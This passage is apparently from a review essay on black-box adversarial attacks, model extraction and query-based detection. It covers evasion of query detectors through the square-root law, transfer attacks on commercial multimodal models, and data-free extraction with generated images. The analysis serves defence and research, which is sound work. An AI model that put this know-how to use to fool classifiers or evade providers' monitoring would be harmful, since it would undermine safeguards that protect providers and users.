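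The provider also serves many kinds of customer, and an attack only has to resemble one of them. Agrawal and colleagues show that the D in their limit is the one for the harmless distribution closest to the attack. For example, a run of near-identical pictures may be very unusual for holidaymakers but normal for a car-park camera. A provider that has to tolerate both, and doesn't know which one it is serving, must use the smaller D.

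Their theorem also assumes that the queries are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Attackers who choose each query based on the last answer break this assumption, so the query counts are only rough guides. A detector can also use the dependence between queries as evidence, as Lee and colleagues do in their test for scores that drift.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that catches every attack query can be of little use if attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even if the detector caught all 20 records. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about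 one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that lower false-positive rate, catching 70% of the intruders' records instead of all of them reduces the share of real alarms from 67% to 58%. Axelsson expected the person in charge to soon learn to ignore an alarm that was usually false.

An image API has the same problem on a larger scale. With 10 million harmless queries a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the provider gets 10,000 false alarms a day. If an attacker sends 300 queries in one day and the detector flags every one, those queries make up about 3% of that day's alarms.

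This calculation underestimates a provider that can group alarms by account, because it treats each alarm separately. Suppose the 10 million queries come from 100,000 customers who send 100 each. If false alarms were independent, a day on which any customer got five or more would come only about once every four months, so an account with 300 alarms would be easy to spot. An attacker who sends one query from each of 300 accounts is much harder to find, because about 9,000 harmless accounts also have exactly one alarm that day. In practice, false alarms are not independent but cluster on customers with repetitive pictures, such as car parks, so the provider's list of suspicious accounts would include many of these harmless customers.

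The number of queries a detector needs also depends on the base rate. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, the evidence has to raise the odds 100,000-fold before an attack is as likely as not. At D = 0.01, this takes about 1,150 queries on average. The rarer attackers are, the more queries each can make before a sensible reviewer would act, which is probably the best argument for the second premise when D is small.

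### Customers who behave like attackers

When D is zero, no number of queries is enough for detection. Khilar considers a provider that looks for groups of accounts working together and judges traffic one week at a time. Ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts.

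Suppose that a harmless group whose queries follow exactly the same distribution as the attackers' turns up in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of the other traffic. If the detector raises a false alarm in at most a share α of ordinary weeks, its chance of catching the attack in a given week is at most

α / π

The proof is short. A week with the attackers has the same distribution as an ordinary week with the harmless group, so the detector fires equally often in both. If it fired in more than α/π of the weeks with the harmless group, those weeks alone would push its overall false-alarm rate above α.

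With α = 1%, the attackers' chance of being caught in a given week is at most 2% if a matching harmless group appears in half of all weeks, and at most 10% if one appears in one week in ten. If one appears in one week in 100 or less, the formula no longer limits that chance. The limit doesn't depend on the number of queries, so it is the same for a campaign of a million queries as for one of ten if harmless groups that behave the same way are equally common.

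An exact match is hard to achieve, however, because it has to cover everything the detector can measure, including order and timing. A customer who tests an image-compression tool may send hundreds of slightly different copies of one photograph, much like someone searching for an adversarial example. But only the attacker's next copy depends on the classifier's last answer, so a detector that measures this dependence has a D above zero again. Khilar likewise concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature in which attackers and customers really differ.

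### The square-root law

Attackers who can't match ordinary traffic exactly may still come close. How much they can then do without being caught is an old question in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagined a criminal who spreads hidden data over many photographs. Investigators have a program that estimates how much hidden data each photograph holds, but a single estimate is too unreliable to convict anyone, so they have to combine the estimates.

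Ker found that the amount of data the criminal can hide safely grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, so four times as many pictures provide room for only twice as much data. In tests with 14,000 photographs, combined detection was still poor with 10 pictures when the data filled 1% of the available space, and with 1,000 pictures when it filled 0.1%. Making the hidden data ten times sparser therefore increased the number of pictures needed about a hundredfold. Above these numbers, detection improved very quickly with a few more pictures.

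In a later talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker (2010) contrasted this with perfect steganography, in which files with hidden data follow exactly the same distribution as files without it. Detection is then impossible, and the amount of data that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the number of files. Perfect steganography corresponds to Khilar's exact match, and Ker doubted whether anyone could know that a real system had achieved it.

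Bash and colleagues proved a square-root law for radio, in which a sender hiding in background noise can get about √n bits across in n uses of the channel. If the sender tries to send more, either the eavesdropper detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably. They trace both laws to the same property of relative entropy, D, which measures the evidence from each use. If the sender shifts the distribution of ordinary signals by a small amount δ, D is roughly proportional to δ², so halving the shift leaves a quarter of the evidence. To keep the total evidence nD constant, the sender must make δ proportional to 1/√n. The total hidden signal over n uses then grows as n · 1/√n = √n.

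Khilar applies this to model extraction. The attacker wants answers to a useful kind of query, say maths questions, which make up a share p of ordinary traffic. The least detectable way to get them is to send real users' queries in their usual proportions, except that a slightly larger share c is useful. The evidence per query is then

D = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) ≈ (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

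If the total over n queries has to stay below ln(1/α), the attacker can add at most about

√( 2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α) )

useful queries to the pn that ordinary users would send anyway. In the chat logs that Khilar studied, p was 1.48%. An attacker who sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680 in all, of which about 290 would be useful at the ordinary rate. At α = 1%, the formula allows about 51 more. Continuing for 48 weeks would raise this to only about 103.

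These figures assume an ideal detector that has an exact description of ordinary traffic and a list of the accounts to watch. If the detector has no such list, the attacker can also hide among users who really do ask mostly maths questions. These users made up 0.25% of accounts in Khilar's logs, which would be 250 in a population of 100,000. Over twelve weeks the attacker could add about 14 accounts that pose as such users.

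Under this law, an attacker who sends fewer queries can be much easier to detect. Suppose the attacker needs exactly those 51 extra useful queries. Spreading them over twelve weeks of traffic leaves total evidence of about 4.3, which raises the odds that an attack is under way by a factor of about 70. Packing them into three weeks at the same weekly volume leaves about 15, which raises the odds by a factor of roughly three million. The attacker sends only a quarter as many queries in total, so the useful ones are less diluted.

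Sending fewer queries helps an attacker avoid detection if the attack needs less information in the first place. At α = 1%, the scores of the attack's queries can differ from harmless ones by about 0.3 standard deviations if it needs 100 queries, but by only 0.03 if it needs 10,000. The number of extra queries an attacker can hide also shrinks as p falls. In a search for an adversarial example, the useful queries are mostly near-copies of one picture. If these make up one in a million ordinary queries, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries can't safely include even one.

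### Evidence over time

As long as D is above zero, imitating customers only delays detection. An attacker who reduces D from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average number of queries needed for detection at α = 1% from 460 to 4,600. That delay may be long enough for someone who needs 300 queries to make one adversarial example, but someone copying a large model may still be detected before finishing.

The provider can use this delay only if its estimate of ordinary traffic is accurate. Ker noticed that the program for estimating hidden data was slightly biased on some kinds of photograph. The bias hardly mattered for one picture, but over many it looked like a small amount of data hidden in every one, and the combined detector produced many false positives. The same would happen with queries. Suppose customers' scores drift upwards by 0.05 standard deviations after the provider has set its threshold.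 A detector meant to flag 1% of harmless accounts would then flag about 3% of those with 100 queries, but over 99% of those with 10,000. Khilar's experiments confirmed that an attacker can cause this problem deliberately by starting slowly while the provider is still collecting its reference data.

Wald's test needs only one running number per account, so the provider could keep it long after deleting the pictures. At D = 0.01, an attack of 300 queries adds 3 to the logarithm of that number on average, multiplying the odds of an attack by about 20. Ten such attacks from the same account add 30, far more than any sensible threshold requires. If the attacker opens a new account each time, the total starts again from zero.

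## How knowledge of similar models replaces queries

The third premise, that an attack can succeed with a short run of queries, looks doubtful because a hard label carries so little information. A label from a classifier with K classes carries at most log₂(K) bits, which is about 10 bits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one bit for a yes-or-no moderation filter. Most hard-label attacks use at most one bit, because they only check whether the original label has changed. A predictable answer carries even less. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries still returned the original label, so each query gave at most 0.63 bits on average.

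An attacker with no prior knowledge would need 150,528 of these bits to learn separately whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* cites earlier work in which the right choice for only the most influential 20% to 30% of values was enough for success rates above 70%. But even 20% comes to about 30,000 bits if the values are unrelated, so an attack that succeeds after a few dozen answers must get most of its information from a source other than those answers.

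An attacker who already knows a direction that leads across the model's decision boundary can find the crossing point by binary search. Each yes-or-no answer halves the range in which the point can lie, so eight queries are enough to locate it to within one of the 255 colour steps.

### A lower bound from the entropy of the boundary

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a lower bound on the number of queries that depends on how much the attacker knows beforehand. They consider a task with two classes that don't overlap. A learning algorithm receives m random training examples and produces a classifier f. The attacker knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know which training examples the algorithm received. The bound uses these definitions:

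- The *adversarial risk* AR(f, ε) is the share of inputs that someone who knows f completely could get misclassified by moving them an ℓ2 distance of at most ε.
- A *q-bounded attacker* asks at most q yes-or-no queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers. The attacker then commits to a rule p that moves every possible input by at most ε. AR(f, p) is the share of inputs that f misclassifies after this move.
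- The *query complexity* is the smallest q with which some attacker can reach AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε) with a probability of at least 99% over the random training set.

Now take the best single rule that an attacker could fix before sending any query, and let s be its chance of reaching that mark. Then

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

A sequence of q yes-or-no answers has at most 2^q possible outcomes, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works with probability at most s, so the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^q · s, and this has to reach 0.99. With K possible labels there are K^q outcomes instead, which divides the lower bound on q by log₂(K).

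Głuch and Urbanke describe s as a measure of the entropy of the decision boundary. It is small if different training sets produce many different boundaries, each of which needs its own rule. If the best fixed rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If it works against half of them, the bound is one query. If it works against 99%, it is a perfect transfer attack and the bound is zero.

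The bound grows only logarithmically, so s has to be below about one in 10⁹⁰ to guarantee even 300 queries. The bound also applies to a rule for all inputs, so it doesn't rule out an attack that fools the classifier on one picture after three queries.

The specific results are for two synthetic tasks. In the first, the two classes lie on parallel line segments, and the classifier gives each point the label of the nearest training example. To get close enough to the best possible result, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m, because each training example affects only the nearby part of the boundary. If the classifier is a straight line instead, Głuch and Urbanke expect two binary searches to find it, however large m is. The second task is to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions with a small neural network. For a simplified model of the network's errors, the bound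 is proportional to d. They think that about d² queries would be enough for the real network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid with roughly that many parameters.

They also prove a more general bound for accurate classifiers:

q ≥ log₂( η / (3Cδ) )

Here δ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and η is the adversarial risk. No input in or near the data may be misclassified for more than a share Cδ of training sets, so C limits how much errors can concentrate on the same inputs. With δ = 0.1%, η = 50% and C = 1, the attacker needs at least eight queries. But if every training set leads to errors on the same inputs, C rises to 1/δ and the bound disappears. Transfer attacks rely on real classifiers being closer to this case.

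### Why models share errors

Adversarial examples tend to carry over between networks trained on similar data. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, also cite evidence that similar architectures help. The best predictor of carry-over they mention is how similar the two models' gradients are. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the picture increases the model's error fastest.

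If the substitute's gradient and the target's gradient are at an angle θ, a small step along the first increases the target's error by cos θ times as much as the best step of the same ℓ2 length. A cosine of 0.1 may sound useless, but two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/388. An attacker without a substitute can estimate the gradient at the boundary by averaging yes-or-no answers for random directions, much as HopSkipJump does. After n queries in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

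√( 2n / (πd) )

as long as n is much smaller than d. Reaching 0.1 for a picture of this size takes about 2,400 queries. A substitute whose gradient has the same cosine gives the attacker that much without any.

Targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, transfer worse than untargeted ones, in which any wrong answer will do. An untargeted attack may succeed by disturbing the target's features in almost any direction. A targeted attack has to move them towards one class, so the direction of that class must also be similar across the models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites a transfer method that fooled some models up to 87.9% of the time in untargeted attacks but at best about 20% of the time in targeted ones.

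The gap between untargeted and targeted success also appears in newer systems. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack called M-Attack averaged 43% untargeted and 14% targeted success on four open multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. For a moderation filter with only two classes, violent and harmless, the two kinds of attack are the same, because a picture that leaves one class enters the other.

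### Using the target's answers to weight local models

A little feedback from the target can make up for much of the weakness of targeted transfer. Cai and colleagues' method, BASES, uses 20 public ImageNet classifiers as substitutes and gives each a weight. It computes a change to the picture that fools the weighted combination and sends the result to the target. The target's scores serve only to adjust the weights for the next attempt. The search therefore has 20 dimensions instead of one for every colour value. Earlier methods that combined substitutes with queries had also reduced the search, but not nearly as far:

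| Targeted attack on the classifier VGG-19 | Dimensions searched | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 261 | 49% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101 | 89% |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92 | 89% |
| BASES | 20 | 2.8 | 93% |

On two other classifiers, BASES succeeded in 99% of targeted attacks, using fewer than two queries on average. Untargeted attacks on all three classifiers succeeded almost every time, with an average of 1.1 or 1.2 queries. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

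These averages evidently leave out failed attempts. BASES stopped after 50 queries, so the 6.8% of attempts that failed on VGG-19 would alone have added 3.4 to the average. With failures included, the average rises to about six queries per attempt, still far fewer than the other methods used.

Much of the success also comes from plain transfer. In a run with 100 pictures on VGG-19, the first query, with all weights equal, succeeded for 54%. Further queries, up to the limit of 50, raised this to 96%. More than half of the successful attacks therefore needed only confirmation from the target that they had worked.

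Cai and colleagues also tried a hard-label version. They prepared a series of altered pictures against VGG-19, then sent them one by one to six other classifiers. The attack fooled five of them almost every time. Against the sixth, a vision transformer whose architecture differs from that of most of the substitute models, it succeeded 18% of the time at first and 63% by the end of the series.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose labels differ from those of the substitutes. With changes of up to 12/255, the untargeted attack succeeded on 91% of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change to the top label counted as success, so a change from "bus" to "vehicle" would have been enough. Targeted attacks on the same service had already come to need far fewer queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that a 2017 attack took about 20,000 queries for one picture, while their own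 2019 method, which used public substitutes, took about 500.

### Attacks without substitutes

Knowledge about pictures in general can also replace queries. SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, typically needs hundreds of queries but no substitute model. At 500 queries and an ℓ2 distance of 10, it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for QEBA, the best rival, and 13% for HopSkipJump. Part of the advantage comes from trying changes that resemble the coarse patterns and textures of the original photograph. These changes reduced SurFree's average distance after 100 queries to 17, from 27 with random changes to individual pixels.

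*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) describes an attack that chooses its starting direction without any query. It finds the frequencies at which the original picture varies most, because classifiers tend to be sensitive to changes at those frequencies. The median distance to ResNet-50's decision boundary was 0.069 in that direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.341 for random noise. The attack had to bring this distance down to 0.05 or less, so it often started close to that limit.

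| Target | Query limit | Success | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 55% | 20 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 97.5% | 36 | 131 |
| ResNet-50 | 3,000 | 100% | 39 | 180 |
| CLIP | 1,000 | 78.5% | 49 | 186 |
| CLIP | 40,000 | 100% | 103 | 1,555 |

CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, served here as a classifier. The query counts cover only successful attacks. The medians understate the queries an attacker should expect to need for one particular picture, because some pictures take far more than others. For CLIP, the mean at the highest limit is 15 times the median. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples were harder to fool. Within 1,000 queries, the attack fooled one such ImageNet model on about half of the pictures.

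On Google Cloud Vision, the attack succeeded on every picture tested, with a median of 21 queries. The allowed change of 0.05 is close to the 12/255 in the BASES test, so the two results are roughly comparable, though Google may well have changed the service between the tests. This evidence suggests that substitute models reduce the number of queries from about 20 to about three. In 2020, the difference would have been hundreds of queries. The attack also used about 15 queries per picture just to choose one of its settings, so it may be possible to reduce the number further.

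### Transfer to multimodal models

The 2022 figures for targeted attacks on commercial systems are out of date. Researchers now attack multimodal models instead of classifiers, often without any feedback from the target. They try to alter a picture so that the model describes a different one, such as describing a sailing boat when shown a photograph of a dog.

The attacker's substitutes are public vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Many multimodal models contain a pre-trained encoder such as CLIP's and may inherit its weaknesses, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They altered pictures by up to 16/255 so that five public encoders would represent them like the chosen target pictures, and then showed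 them to commercial models. For each model they used 1,000 pairs of pictures:

| Earlier model | Targeted success | Model tested in August 2026 | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 56–61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | Claude Opus 5 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% |

The average for the five models tested in August was 66.7%. The first BASES query in 2022 also used no feedback and succeeded for 54% of pictures, but its target was a research classifier with the same classes as the substitute models.

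"Success" is defined fairly loosely here. An attack succeeded if another language model gave the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture a similarity score of at least 0.5, which roughly means they share a main subject. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* and got success rates of 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who only needs the model to miss what is in the picture has a much easier task than one who needs a precise false description.

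Yuan and colleagues also show that success depends heavily on using several substitutes. When they used one version of CLIP instead of three, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. Their explanation is that each substitute's gradient mixes directions shared with other models and directions peculiar to that substitute, and only the shared ones help against the target. Letting the commercial models reason before answering made little difference, which suggests that the attack takes effect when the model processes the picture, before it starts reasoning.

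Success still varies a good deal with the target. Among open models, the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded 81% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B but only 28% on Gemma-3-27B. It is also unclear whether newer models are more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69% success on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models when the substitute was ALBEF, an older public model.

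### What the query counts leave out

These query counts leave out the work of training the local substitute models, which someone else has already done on a large collection of pictures. An attacker who can download the models needs little extra effort. Cai and colleagues took theirs from a free software library that offered 56 ImageNet classifiers. With 20 substitutes, computing one query took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so a typical attack needed about a minute of computing.

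Developing the attack can also take queries that don't appear in the final count. Jia and colleagues chose three of their settings by trying 12 combinations on 100 pairs of pictures for each of six commercial models, which meant 1,200 altered pictures per model for an attack that nominally uses no feedback. Someone who downloads the finished attack doesn't have to repeat this tuning. The August results are a cleaner test because those models played no part in the tuning. Average success fell from 75.0% on the original six models to 66.7% on the August ones, but the strongest competing attack, which took its settings from an earlier paper, fell further, from 58.9% to 45.2%. The newer models were probably harder to fool, and the tuning seems to have carried over reasonably well.

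The objection is stronger when the target is unlike any public model. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not find enough varied models for tasks other than ordinary image classification. Their three research targets and the substitutes were all trained on ImageNet. The Google result shows that the labels don't have to match, but the pictures were still everyday photographs. A classifier for a company's own X-ray images could differ much more from any public model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* notes that attacks with substitutes become much less effective when the substitute and target differ in architecture or in the kind of picture they handle, although using several substitutes can help.

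An attacker without a suitable public model can train a substitute on the target's answers, perhaps with generated images as the inputs. Maho and colleagues object that this takes a considerable number of queries before the attacker has a single adversarial example. The objection matters less the more pictures the attacker wants to alter. If training takes 5,000 queries, it adds five queries per picture for someone with 1,000 pictures, but 5,000 for someone who only wants to post the war-film frame.

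## Using generated images in place of queries

Training a substitute model on the target's answers long required sending the target thousands or millions of images. Shi and colleagues instead trained the substitute mostly on images from a public generator. Their 2025 paper is the clearest statement of the claim that generated data can replace queries.

### Generators that learned from the target

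Attackers used generated pictures before good generators were public. In data-free extraction, the attacker starts with no pictures and trains a generator alongside the substitute. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the substitute and the target disagree, while the substitute learns to match the target's outputs. Training the generator requires information about how the target's output changes when a picture changes slightly. The attacker can't look inside the target, so methods such as DFME and MAZE estimate this from the target's outputs on slightly altered versions of each picture, which takes extra queries.

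The generator also starts with random weights, so its first images are noise. Thesia and Suthar (2026) call this the cold-start problem in *DiMEx*. The attacker sends thousands of these images as queries, and the burst of noise is an obvious sign of an attack.

These methods can work very well with enough queries. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven data-free attacks, each with 20 million queries, against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned soft labels. The best attack, DisGUIDE, produced a copy with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the target. The two weakest attacks produced copies with 35% and 46% accuracy.

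A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, has no cold start if someone else has already trained it on many captioned pictures. Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, believed they were the first to use one for model extraction. They prompted it with class names, had the target label a limited number of the pictures, and gave the rest the labels of similar pictures. They limited the number of calls to reduce the risk of detection and the cost.

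### Pre-training on class names

Shi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, with "a photo of a" and the name of each class. They generated 200,000 pictures per task and shrank them to the size the target expects. The substitute first trains on these pictures, with the class name from the prompt as the label, so this stage requires no queries to the target. The attacker then sends the target some of the pictures, with the same number from each class and no picture sent twice, and trains the substitute further on the target's answers.

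The table gives the substitutes' accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The four tasks whose names begin with "Image" are ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

| Task | Queries | Substitute, hard labels | Substitute, soft labels | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 73.6% | 83.6% | 92.5% |
| ImageYellow | 50 | 64.1% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 62.4% | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 70.0% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
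| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.5% | 88.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 46.0% | 58.5% | 64.6% |

The paper's text gives 87% for CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, but the results table gives 81.5%. The table's figure is more plausible for hard labels because it fits the other points on the curve: 80.6% with no queries, 84.2% with 10,000 and 87.9% with 200,000.

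With the same small budgets, five earlier data-free methods scored between 10% and 14% on the ten-class tasks, little better than guessing, as one would expect from generators that are still producing noise. Shi and colleagues also compare against the earlier methods with a hundred times as many queries, but a hundred times 30 is still only 3,000. For CIFAR-100, they mention in the text 2 million queries for the earlier methods against 150,000, about thirteen times as many.

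The earlier methods compare better when they get the query budgets they need. DisGUIDE reached 94.0% with 20 million queries, well above any CIFAR-10 result in the table. The targets were not identical, but using generated images seems to require far fewer queries and produce a less accurate copy.

The earlier methods' performance with few queries also depends on the set-up. Shi and colleagues report 10.5% accuracy for DFME after 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, but Thesia and Suthar report that DFME's copy agreed with the target on 25% of pictures after 2,000 queries and 62% after 10,000. The second paper deserves less weight because it misattributes some well-known work and misstates what PRADA stands for. Still, the two sets of results differ too much for DFME's poor performance with few queries to be a fixed property of the method.

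### What the queries add

On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 queries raised the substitute's accuracy only from 80.6% to 81.5%, and 200,000 queries raised it by about seven points. When Shi and colleagues skipped the pre-training and trained the substitute only on the 5,000 labelled pictures, its accuracy was 47.9%. Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%.

The small gain on CIFAR-10 makes sense, because the attacker knows what each picture was supposed to show and can guess most of the labels. A label from ten classes can carry up to 3.3 bits of information, but if the target returned the expected class for 90% of the pictures, a label would carry at most 0.8 bits on average.

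The result with 30 queries is therefore less impressive than it looks. Thirty queries cover three images per class and return at most about 100 bits of information. The substitute may well have been close to 73.6% before it received any labels, but the paper reports scores without queries only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A substitute that reaches 80.6% accuracy without contacting the target is a separate classifier for the same task, built from public tools, not a copy. Test accuracy doesn't show the difference. A better measure would be how often the substitute agrees with the target, especially on pictures the target gets wrong. The distinction matters to a company that wants to protect its model, but less to someone preparing a transfer attack, who only needs a substitute with similar weaknesses.

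In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated 250 pictures for each CIFAR-10 class and had the target model label them, along with thousands of noisy near-copies. Their substitute model's accuracy was 80.6% with the near-copies and 67.2% without them. Shi and colleagues also got 80.6%, with no queries but 80 times as many generated pictures. The match is partly luck, because the experiments used different models, but it suggests that an attacker can replace queries with more generated pictures, at least for classes as familiar as cats and trucks.

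Generating the pictures takes time, however. Ye and colleagues needed about ten hours to make 2,500, and at that pace 200,000 would take over a month. Shi and colleagues use online generators, so their attacker also makes 200,000 requests that another company can log. Requests for photos of churches and parachutes would hardly look suspicious to that company, though. The attacker can also reuse the pictures against any target with the same classes.

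### Subjects that a generator doesn't know

Class names describe the contents of CIFAR-10 well, but they don't describe every classifier's subject as well. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that prompts built from class names work poorly when the names lack context or don't capture what the target detects. They expect this to be a particular problem in specialised fields, where the most valuable models tend to be, and give a satellite image classifier as one example.

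Their own method starts from one real picture per class. It writes prompts, has the target classify the resulting pictures, and keeps the prompts whose pictures the target most consistently puts in the intended class. They report up to 22.2% better accuracy than with class names or hand-written prompts at a low query budget. The attacker no longer needs to know the class names, but each round of pictures depends on the target's earlier outputs, a pattern that a provider could try to detect.

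Ye and colleagues' copy of a skin-cancer classifier scored 90.1%, close to the target's 92.3%. But generated images seem to have helped much less with skin cancer than with everyday objects. The skin-cancer task has only two classes, and a copy trained on pure noise labelled by the target scored 82.3%, compared with 38.3% on CIFAR-10.

They also built a small collection from videos, some downloaded and some filmed themselves, to test pictures that the generator had presumably never seen. The substitute reached 86.1% on these. This shows that the generator doesn't need to have seen the particular pictures, but it is little evidence about unfamiliar subjects, since the collection consists of cats, dogs and birds.

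Free public classifiers already make good substitutes for a target that recognizes everyday classes, so an attacker may not need generated images there. Generated images should be most useful when nobody has published a classifier for the target's classes but a public generator can draw them. Many commercial classifiers probably meet both conditions, though none of these experiments measured how many.

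### Hard labels, soft labels and the 98.68% success rate

The abstract of Shi and colleagues' paper reports a 98.68% attack success rate alongside the hundredfold saving in queries. The transfer attack reached that rate with soft labels and 150,000 queries. With hard labels and the same number of queries, the success rate was 70.79%. Both figures are for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. With the same number of queries, the best earlier method reached 56.83% with soft labels and 55.43% with hard labels.

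Shi and colleagues gave the transfer attack thirty times as many queries as the CIFAR-10 extraction because they consider the attack harder. The 5,000-query result and the 98.68% come from different experiments, one on copying a model and one on fooling a model.

Soft labels also helped extraction considerably. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 5,000 soft labels gave a slightly better CIFAR-10 substitute than 200,000 hard labels, 88.8% against 87.9%. In Thesia and Suthar's CIFAR-10 tests, soft labels increased the copy's agreement with the target by 17 percentage points at 2,000 queries, 10 at 10,000 and 5 at 100,000, which suggests that the advantage is largest when queries are scarce. Returning only the top class therefore hinders extraction most when the attacker sends few queries.

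The soft-label attack results look odd. Shi and colleagues report six success rates for CIFAR-10, from targeted and untargeted versions of three ways of computing the change. All six rates for CIFAR-100 are exactly one percentage point higher, to two decimal places, and the same is true of all six rates for DFME. Separate experiments averaged over three runs would hardly ever produce this pattern. It may be a mistake in preparing the table, but the 98.68% is weak evidence until someone explains the pattern or reproduces the results.

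In another series of results in the paper, the success rate rises from 68.79% with 10,000 queries to 99.32% with 200,000. The substitute's accuracies in this series match those in the hard-label experiments, but the final success rate fits only the soft-label ones. This mismatch makes it hard to tell how well the attack would work with 10,000 hard labels.

More accurate substitutes were not always better for attacks. When Shi and colleagues tested the substitute at different stages of pre-training, its accuracy kept improving, but the attack success rate peaked within the first five passes through the data and then declined. They advise attackers to stop pre-training early. To decide when to stop, an attacker would have to test altered pictures on the target, which takes more queries, or guess from experience with other models.

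An attacker with many pictures to alter may still find 150,000 queries acceptable. The hard-label attack of January 2026, which needs no substitute, averaged about 180 queries per picture on ResNet-50. At that rate, the substitute would take fewer queries in total after about 830 pictures, though the two figures come from different datasets.

### The argument for query efficiency

Shi and colleagues also offer a short proof that pre-training on generated pictures reduces the number of queries. They define the transferability T as the probability that an altered picture fools the target, given that it fools the substitute. If the attacker tries one picture after another and the attempts are independent, the expected number of queries until one succeeds is

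E[Q] = 1 / T

The comparison is between a substitute model pre-trained on generated images and one trained on real images without pre-training. If the first has a higher T, it needs fewer queries.

The proof assumes the higher T that it was meant to establish. The justification given is that diverse generated images broaden the substitute's decision boundary, but a broader boundary isn't necessarily closer to the target's. At one point, the text attributes the saving in queries to "reduced transferability", which would instead increase the number of queries.

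Even if the proof were valid, the reduction in queries would be tiny compared with the 150,000 used to train the substitute, which 1/T leaves out. Using the reported success rates for T, the attacker needs 1.4 queries per success with hard labels and 1.01 with soft labels, a difference of less than half a query.

### What a query detector would see

Shi and colleagues did not test any query detectors. They say such attacks are difficult to defend against, but they infer this from the small number of queries and the natural look of the images.

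For detectors that look for near-copies, the inference is reasonable. Each picture is new and goes to the target only once, so a detector like Blacklight has nothing to match. A detector that examines the whole distribution of an account's queries could still notice something. Yang and colleagues tested four detectors on batches of 50 pictures from six diffusion models:

| Detector | Generated batches flagged | Real batches flagged | Average queries needed, one-in-a-million false alarms |
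|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0% | 0% | no evidence at this batch size |
| SEAT | 5% | 1.5% | about 27,000 |
| FDINet | 81% | 1% | about 210 |
| Model-Guardian | 97% | 1% | about 160 |

The last column gives the limit for sequential tests, ln(1/α)/D, calculated from the flag rates. The calculation assumes that batches are independent and that honest customers send only real pictures, so it is a rough guide to how much the detectors differ.

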